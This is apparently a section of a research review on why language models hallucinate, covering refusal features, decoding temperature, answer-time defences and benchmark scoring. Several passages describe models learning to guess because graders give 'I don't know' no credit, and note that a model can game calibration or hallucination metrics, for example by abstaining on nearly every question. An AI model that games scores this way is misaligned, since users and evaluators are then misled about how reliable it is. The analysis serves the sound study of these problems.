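A model's internal signal for truth can stay much the same even when tuning changes its behaviour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a version that had only been through SFT and with Meta's finished Instruct model. They gave each model true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in a country, and computed the difference between its average internal vectors for the two. This "truthfulness direction" was very similar in all three models. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base model's direction was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate in the SFT version than one built from that version's own direction, and at most 2.3 points less accurate in the Instruct model.

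The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, the SFT version 99% and the Instruct model 98%. SFT alone can therefore make a model refuse nearly all harmful requests while leaving the truthfulness direction almost intact, so we can't infer how tuning changed a model's behaviour from an internal signal that barely changed. The figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often SFT makes a model admit that it doesn't know something.

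To find out why tuning makes models more confident, Du and colleagues also examined "entropy neurons", which spread or concentrate next-token probabilities without changing their order. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal that chat models use when they decline to answer. They worked mainly with the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal vectors into a small number of "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning.

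The models answered questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" feature responded to the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exists.

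The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but their features also affected the chat models. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma chat model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the other two models. The researchers strengthened the feature by adding vectors about twice as long as the model's own internal vectors, so the feature may have less influence at its normal strength.

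The "unknown" feature also reduced the model's attention to the subject's name, even for known subjects. Ghosal and colleagues and Dang and colleagues found a similar loss of attention after fine-tuning on obscure or unknown facts. SFT on such facts might therefore impair recall through the same mechanism, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

Their results suggest that chat training connected an existing signal to refusal. Google's developers had included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucinations. This part of the training should remove false answers that a base model would have guessed. But the connection was incomplete. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, another feature, associated with uncertainty, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, yet the model still gave those answers.

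### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how such a safeguard works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The researchers replaced parts of the model with more interpretable features, traced which features activated which, and tested the result by intervening in the original model.

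Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". Artificially activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport.

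Haiku had already been through post-training, so the unfinished sentence shows how it behaves without the chat format, not how its base version behaved. It also shows that the same parameters can produce a guess or a refusal depending on the format. In the open models that Huang and colleagues tested, the chat template instead multiplied confident errors. A template's effect on guessing evidently depends on the habits that developers have trained into the model.

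Haiku's safeguard can fail when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them enough, Haiku refused. It had also refused when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. This may help explain why chat models invent references, an error that Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason to expect.

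These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to use strong interventions. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit they identified must be incomplete.

### Who trained the safeguard, and on what?

Lindsey and colleagues regard guessing as a natural result of pretraining, which fine-tuning then reduces. On this view, when a model invents an answer, SFT is to blame only for not building a better safeguard against guessing. That fits Haiku and Gemma 2, whose developers trained them to refuse. The same conclusion doesn't follow for models fine-tuned on data in which every question gets a specific answer.

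In Haiku's circuit, a training example that gives a specific answer about an unfamiliar person trains the model to suppress its "can't answer" features when they should stay on. Enough of these examples could weaken the safeguard or stop it from forming. This would explain why, in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the same refusals in the training data had far more effect when the other answers contained only facts the model already knew.

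It is also unclear how much of the safeguard comes from SFT, because Haiku and the Gemma chat models had finished all their training, including any stages after SFT. OLMo 3 rarely refused to write a biography until it had been through DPO, which came after SFT. If other developers' models behave the same way, SFT may leave most of the guessing in place and later training may remove it. To measure SFT's contribution, researchers would have to trace these features in models that differ only in their SFT data, and count how often each model answers while its "unknown" features are active.

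## How much do decoding and sampling contribute?

Decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, is often partly random. This randomness adds false answers when a model half-knows a fact, but not when it knows nothing. Models also make many errors without randomness. The models that Huang and colleagues tested always chose their most probable token and still got 42% to 62% of the questions wrong.

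### Three ways to pick a token

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which developers often adjust first with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $t$ the decoder draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}.$$

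Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and I'll call this plain sampling. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. As the temperature $t$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so researchers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens by sampling only from the most likely ones, taken in order until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.9. Very unlikely tokens matter in long texts because every step is another chance to draw one. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

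With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-V3 would have given the same date for Adam Kalai's birthday each time, but probably still a wrong one.

### Half-known and unknown facts

Suppose a calibrated model gives five possible answers to a question the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always gives the first answer and, since the model is calibrated, is right 50% of the time. Plain sampling gives the first answer half the time, the second a fifth of the time and so on, so it is right

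$$0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 32\%$$

of the time. Now suppose the model knows nothing about the answer and gives ten candidates a probability of 0.1 each. Whichever one the decoder picks has a 10% chance of being right, so both methods are right 10% of the time.

| How often the answer is right | Half-known fact | Unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 42.5% | 10% |
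| Top-p with a limit of 0.9 | 34% | 10% |
| Plain sampling | 32% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 26% | 10% |

For a calibrated model, plain sampling gives at most 25 fewer right answers per 100 questions than greedy decoding. If the most likely answer has probability $m$, greedy decoding is right with probability $m$ and plain sampling with probability at least $m^2$. The difference, $m - m^2$, is never more than 0.25.

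This calculation treats each answer as a single choice, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. A model might give a probability of 0.3 to a sentence starting with "It" that names the right town, 0.3 to one starting with "The" that also names it, and 0.4 to the bare name of a wrong town. Greedy decoding would then pick the wrong town, even though the right town has a total probability of 0.6.

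The calculation also assumes that the model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models aren't reliably calibrated when they write out their reasoning before answering. If a model is badly calibrated, sampling can reduce errors. For example, a model that gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3 is always wrong with greedy decoding, but right 30% of the time with plain sampling.

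### What happens to accuracy when the temperature changes?

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, made an early measurement of how much sampling reduces factual accuracy. They gave base models of five sizes a sentence to continue, and counted the names in the continuation that didn't appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. The method is crude because it counts a true name as an error if the page doesn't mention it, but its results correlated well with an expert's judgement. The table covers four of the sizes, using true sentences as prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

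| Parameters | Unsupported names, top-p 0.9 | Unsupported names, greedy | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 24% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 31% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 37% |

Greedy decoding removed a larger share of the errors in the larger models. That fits the two cases above, since a model that has at least half-learned more facts can get more of them wrong through random sampling. But even in the largest model, most of the errors remained. For example, it named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*, instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar novels.

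Greedy text also tended to repeat itself. After a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model repeated a statistic from the American Cancer Society over and over. Such text makes few new claims, so a lower error rate doesn't make it better.

Temperature made much less difference in a recent test of tuned models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. An answer failed if it contained neither accepted value or added a wrong one, so "I don't know" counted as a failure.

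| Failed answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.5% | 30.4% |

Turning off random sampling lowered the failure rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, and in Gemma the rate rose. Sampling accounts for very few of the failures, at least for these models and questions.

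*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) seems to contradict this. In five tuned models, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, and two small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. However, the test used only questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so sampling could lose right answers but never gain any. The results therefore measure how fragile the right answers are rather than how many errors sampling adds overall. The temperatures also went well above 1, where decoding gives unlikely tokens a higher probability than the model assigns them.

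Low temperatures don't reliably help when models answer from documents either, although errors in that task are different from the ones counted here. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), temperature 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For a given model, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 points.

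### When one error leads to another

A decoder can't change a token after generating it, and every later token depends on those before it. One wrong token can therefore determine the rest of a name or, in a longer text, lead to several false statements.

Lee and colleagues' experiment also tested how a falsehood affects the text after it. When the prompt was a false sentence instead of a true one, the share of unsupported names in the largest model's output rose from 33.3% to 40.5% with top-p sampling and from 20.9% to 28.0% with greedy decoding. The increase was therefore about as large without sampling as with it. In one example, the greedy continuation of "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol" recommended too much red meat, sugar and fat. The true and false prompts may also have differed in subject, and the model hadn't written the false sentences itself, so this is only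 indirect evidence about how a model's own mistakes affect its later text.

Errors can build on each other whatever caused the first one. Suppose a calibrated model is writing a woman's biography and gives one occupation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and nine later claims are right only if the occupation is. In cases like this, greedy decoding gets the occupation wrong 40% of the time and plain sampling 48%. Each biography therefore averages 4 false claims out of ten with greedy decoding and 4.8 with sampling. The dependence between claims multiplies the errors by ten in both cases, so sampling still causes only a sixth of the false claims in the sampled biographies.

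Randomness may do more harm at some points in a sentence than at others. Lee and colleagues suspected that it is worst near the end, because "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false until the model adds a profession. They therefore designed a version of top-p sampling that lowers the limit as each sentence goes on:

$$p_k = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{k-1}\},$$

where $k$ is the token's position in the sentence. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the limit starts at 0.9, falls by a tenth with each token and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token on. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, unsupported names fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% with greedy decoding, and the text repeated itself much less than greedy text did. At the same level of diversity, the method also made fewer errors than top-p sampling with a constant lower limit, which supports the idea that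 the position matters.

### Do confident errors survive resampling?

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors that tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had made with greedy decoding. They then sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral: same false answer | Mistral: right answer | Qwen: same false answer | Qwen: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
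| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At temperature 0.7, a common setting, Mistral repeated 68.4% of its confident errors in all ten samples. Higher temperatures changed more of these answers, but mostly to other wrong ones. This is not surprising for obscure facts, since on the PopQA questions that Mistral got confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of only 42 among possible first tokens. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6.

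The errors persist so often partly because of how Huang and colleagues chose them. A three-token answer that just passes the 0.95 threshold has a joint probability of about 0.86, so plain sampling should repeat it about six times out of seven, whether it is true or false. Confident errors also make up only 11% of the tuned Mistral's errors and 13% of the tuned Qwen's. The experiment shows that sampling doesn't cause confident errors and rarely fixes them, but it doesn't show how sampling affects the other errors.

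### Five defences at answering time

If the model's probabilities are the problem, a developer might still catch the errors without retraining. Huang and colleagues tried five defences on 4,422 questions, half of which the models had answered with confident errors and half with confident right answers:

- a prompt that told the model to reply "I do not know" if it was unsure
- a second turn that asked the model to check its answer
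- five samples, with an abstention if fewer than 60% agreed
- DoLa, a decoding method that subtracts part of an earlier layer's token scores from the final scores
- an abstention whenever the entropy of the model's probabilities exceeded a tuned threshold

Each cell in the table gives the share of confident errors removed, then the share of right answers kept. The first row is a control with ordinary greedy decoding.

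| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy control | 3.7%, 99.8% | 0.5%, 100% | 3.2%, 99.7% | 0.5%, 98.8% |
| "I do not know" prompt | 7.8%, 97.2% | 74.8%, 65.2% | 5.0%, 98.7% | 18.3%, 92.0% |
| Self-check | 6.8%, 99.2% | 6.0%, 99.3% | 13.4%, 93.6% | 99.5%, 1.9% |
| Five samples | 6.3%, 99.0% | 1.5%, 100% | 5.2%, 99.5% | 4.6%, 98.6% |
| DoLa | 6.2%, 99.5% | 5.7%, 80.5% | 3.4%, 99.0% | 2.2%, 98.3% |
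| Entropy threshold | 8.3%, 97.7% | 7.7%, 98.3% | 7.4%, 98.7% | 4.8%, 99.0% |

Defences that kept at least 97% of the right answers removed at most 8.3% of the errors. That figure overstates their benefit, because the control also appeared to remove up to 3.7% of the errors.

The 97% requirement is a choice, though, and it excludes the most effective result. The "I do not know" prompt removed three quarters of Qwen's confident errors, but also a third of its right answers. On this evenly divided test, that is a net gain. But in Huang and colleagues' main results, Qwen gave 5,140 confident right answers and only 1,768 confident errors. At the same rates, the prompt would remove about 1,320 errors and 1,790 right answers. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than keeping about 1.4 right answers, as it might well in medicine.

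### Why sampling matters less after tuning

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Suppose that, without teaching the model anything, it raises the probability of the most likely answer in each of the two earlier cases to 0.96 and splits the remaining 0.04 evenly among the other answers.

| | Half-known, before | Half-known, after | Unknown, before | Unknown, after |
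|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with greedy decoding | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Right with plain sampling | 32% | 48.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Two samples agree | 32% | 92% | 10% | 92% |

Sampling lowered accuracy on the half-known fact by 18 points before tuning, but only by 1.5 points after. A study that samples its answers would therefore record fewer errors after tuning, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning, even though the model has learned nothing new.

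As the last row shows, disagreement between samples helped distinguish the unknown fact from the half-known one before tuning. After tuning, samples agree equally often on both, so a developer learns almost nothing by comparing samples.

Huang and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's samples spread over answers with different meanings. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, barely above chance, in tuned ones. In a further test on confident answers from two tuned models, agreement among ten samples scored 0.535 and 0.516. This test is especially hard because nearly all the samples agree when the model is confident. Even so, the entropy of the model's final token probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732 on the same answers, so the model's output still contained some sign of error that comparing samples missed.

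*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature makes samples more varied but doesn't consistently improve hallucination detection, since some of the added variety is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

It is unclear how much of this concentration comes from SFT. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that tuned models' sampled answers all amounted to the same response on 40% of questions by its main measure and 79% by another. After testing the stages separately in two model families, it attributes this to DPO rather than SFT. The severity varied about fifty-fold between families. But in Tülu 3, as mentioned earlier, first-token entropy already fell at the SFT stage. SFT therefore probably makes errors somewhat less dependent on sampling, and DPO probably has a larger effect.

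## Do accuracy benchmarks explain why models keep guessing?

A base model guesses, but its developers could teach it to stop during the several stages of training that follow. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after these stages because most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. They are right about how benchmarks are scored, but the evidence that this scoring keeps models guessing is weaker, and models with nearly the same accuracy differ widely in how often they guess.

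### Why a guess costs nothing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, even 1%.

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will score lower on accuracy benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that guesses, even if the abstaining model never says anything false.

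A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what two guesses would earn.

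| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Guess at 30% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint lists the penalty at a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

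### How common is this scoring?

The preprint reviews ten benchmarks that feature in influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, as well as SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair software so that it passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so a confident guess can be more likely to get credit than to be correct.

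However, few of these benchmarks test whether a model can recall an obscure fact. Picking the most likely of ten options in an exam is reasonable, and a model could learn to do that without learning to invent birthdays. The argument holds only if learning to guess on exam questions also makes models guess about obscure facts, and we can't tell that from the scoring rules alone.

Where a benchmark does test recall, the scoring rule can determine which model ranks higher. In the SimpleQA results given earlier, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy but gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If each error lost a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank higher. If each error lost a full point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the zero scored by a program that always replied "I don't know".

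Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding separate hallucination tests to the existing benchmarks would be enough to stop models from guessing. They contrast guessing with overuse of the opening word "Certainly", which one test can cure because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining does lower them, so a developer who improves the hallucination score may see most of the other scores fall.

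### Telling the model what an error costs

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself. Their sample instruction is to answer only if more than $t$ confident, and it lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". In the *Nature* version of the paper, they call such tests "open-rubric" evaluations.

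If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, models that guess freely rank higher when the penalty is low, so the ranking depends on a number that the benchmark's designers picked. If the benchmark states the penalty, the same model can do well at any penalty by guessing more when it is low. Evaluators can then vary the penalty and check whether the model's errors and abstentions change as they should. The preprint calls this property behavioural calibration. It also recommends adding stated penalties to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of building new ones.

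The proposal depends on models being able to estimate their own confidence reasonably well. Tuned models tend to overstate it, and the "I do not know" prompt that Huang and colleagues tried removed most of the confident errors in only one of four models. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer will still give it when the threshold is 90%. But the penalty would give such a model a very low score, which would at least expose the problem and give developers a reason to fix it.

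Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score beside its main score, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. They consider this compatible with penalties for wrong answers. A calibration score would tell users how far to trust a model's stated confidence, but unlike a penalty, it would not reward the model for withholding doubtful answers. As they point out, a model can push its expected calibration error towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That model could score well on this measure and still answer every question.

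### From a score to a model's parameters

Benchmarks can affect guessing only if developers either use the results, for instance to choose between training data sets or pick a checkpoint to release, or grade answers the same way in reinforcement learning. The evidence for these routes differs considerably.

The effect of rewards is the best supported, by the reinforcement-learning runs of Kang and colleagues. Their model learned to guess under a reward that deducted as much for abstaining as for a wrong answer, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading on a different scale. So a grader that treats "I don't know" as an error can train a model to guess. The runs don't show how many commercial developers use such graders for factual questions.

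The relabelling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how selecting by accuracy would affect SFT data. The table gives the scores a benchmark might assign to their two models at their best points in training.

| | True answers | "I don't know" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Score with no penalty | 43.0 | 36.3 |
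| Score with a penalty of 1 | −14.0 | 13.9 |

A developer who compared only accuracy would pick the data that produce two and a half times as many false answers. A penalty above about 0.2 points per error would reverse that choice. This calculation shows the clearest way a benchmark could increase hallucination through SFT, but it doesn't show that any developer has chosen data this way.

Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy can also reduce errors. The model trained on true answers never abstained, so its most accurate checkpoint also had the fewest errors. Stopping there instead of training for 50 passes avoided about four errors per 100 questions, most of them on facts that the model had known. Selecting for accuracy therefore discourages factual forgetting, although it also encourages guessing.

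The evidence about what developers do is indirect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that training optimises what researchers measure, but the lack of calibration results in recent model reports shows only what developers publish. Their position paper has no new experiments and relies on a preprint by Kalai and colleagues for the claim that current scoring promotes hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue for the link between scoring and training but do not test it.

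Some known training choices also go against the incentive to guess. Google included refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucinations, and Llama 3's developers tried to match their instruction examples to what the model knew. A better test would run the same post-training twice, choosing data and checkpoints by accuracy in one run and by a score that penalises wrong answers in the other, and then compare the number of false answers.

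### Do equally accurate models guess equally often?

If accuracy benchmarks determined how often models guess, developers competing on the same leaderboards should end up with models that guess about equally often. AA-Omniscience lets us check this. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, equivalent to a one-point penalty per error. Its hallucination rate, as before, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

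Jackson and colleagues found that only three of the models they tested had net scores above zero in November 2025. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Most did worse than a model that always abstained, which would have scored zero.

The table also compares later models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from scores that the publisher had rounded. Version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

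| | Version | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | about 40% | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | about 22% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | about 37% | about 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

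Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. The two Gemini 3 models are a more informative comparison because they come from the same developer. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports that the newer model was one point less accurate but gave just over half as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 once led Artificial Analysis' accuracy rankings but had a net score of only 20.

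The latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show the same split. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46, because it rarely gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable's score would drop to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

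So developers can reduce guessing a great deal without giving up much accuracy, and some have. This counts against the view that the pressure from benchmarks is overwhelming. Benchmarks may still have some effect, since those developers might have reduced guessing sooner, or further, under different scoring. But developers evidently had different priorities under the same public benchmarks. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy.

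A model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining on nearly every question. On the first version of the test, Jackson and colleagues at one point listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy or the net score.

### Are the leaderboards changing?

According to the preprint, Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used. Their use seems to have grown since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI, and Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its main index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of that index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

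That is enough to make abstaining worthwhile in some cases. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. The test then contributes 8.5 points to the model's index. If the model abstains on ten more questions, three of which it would have got right and seven wrong, its accuracy falls to 57%, but its hallucination rate falls from 50% to about 30% and the contribution rises to 9.2 points. If the test scored only accuracy, the same change would lower the model's score by three percentage points.

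The weight is small and applies to only one test in the index. But if models start to guess less on this test and keep guessing on comparable tests that have no penalty, that would be evidence that scoring affects what developers train for.

### Benchmarks and the imitation account

The benchmark account is compatible with the imitation account. If SFT examples teach a model to guess, benchmarks could explain why developers keep using those examples or fail to undo their effect later.

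Accuracy benchmarks reward guessing whether a model learned it in pretraining, SFT or reinforcement learning, and developers have equally little reason to change it in each case. Evidence of this incentive therefore doesn't show which stage the guessing came from.

The remedy of relabelling SFT data with "I don't know" lowers accuracy somewhat, so developers are more likely to use it if others judge their models by a score that penalises wrong answers.

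<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out the Nature article's open-rubric experiments. The research tool marked nature.com's page as not to be used and said not to look for it elsewhere, and the researcher left it to you whether the copy at astrid-online.it (S3) may be used. I saw no decision, so I took nothing from it here; the account of stated penalties rests on the 2025 preprint. An earlier section already draws on the Nature version, so you may want to check that too. The researcher also had no time to search for critics' replies. -->
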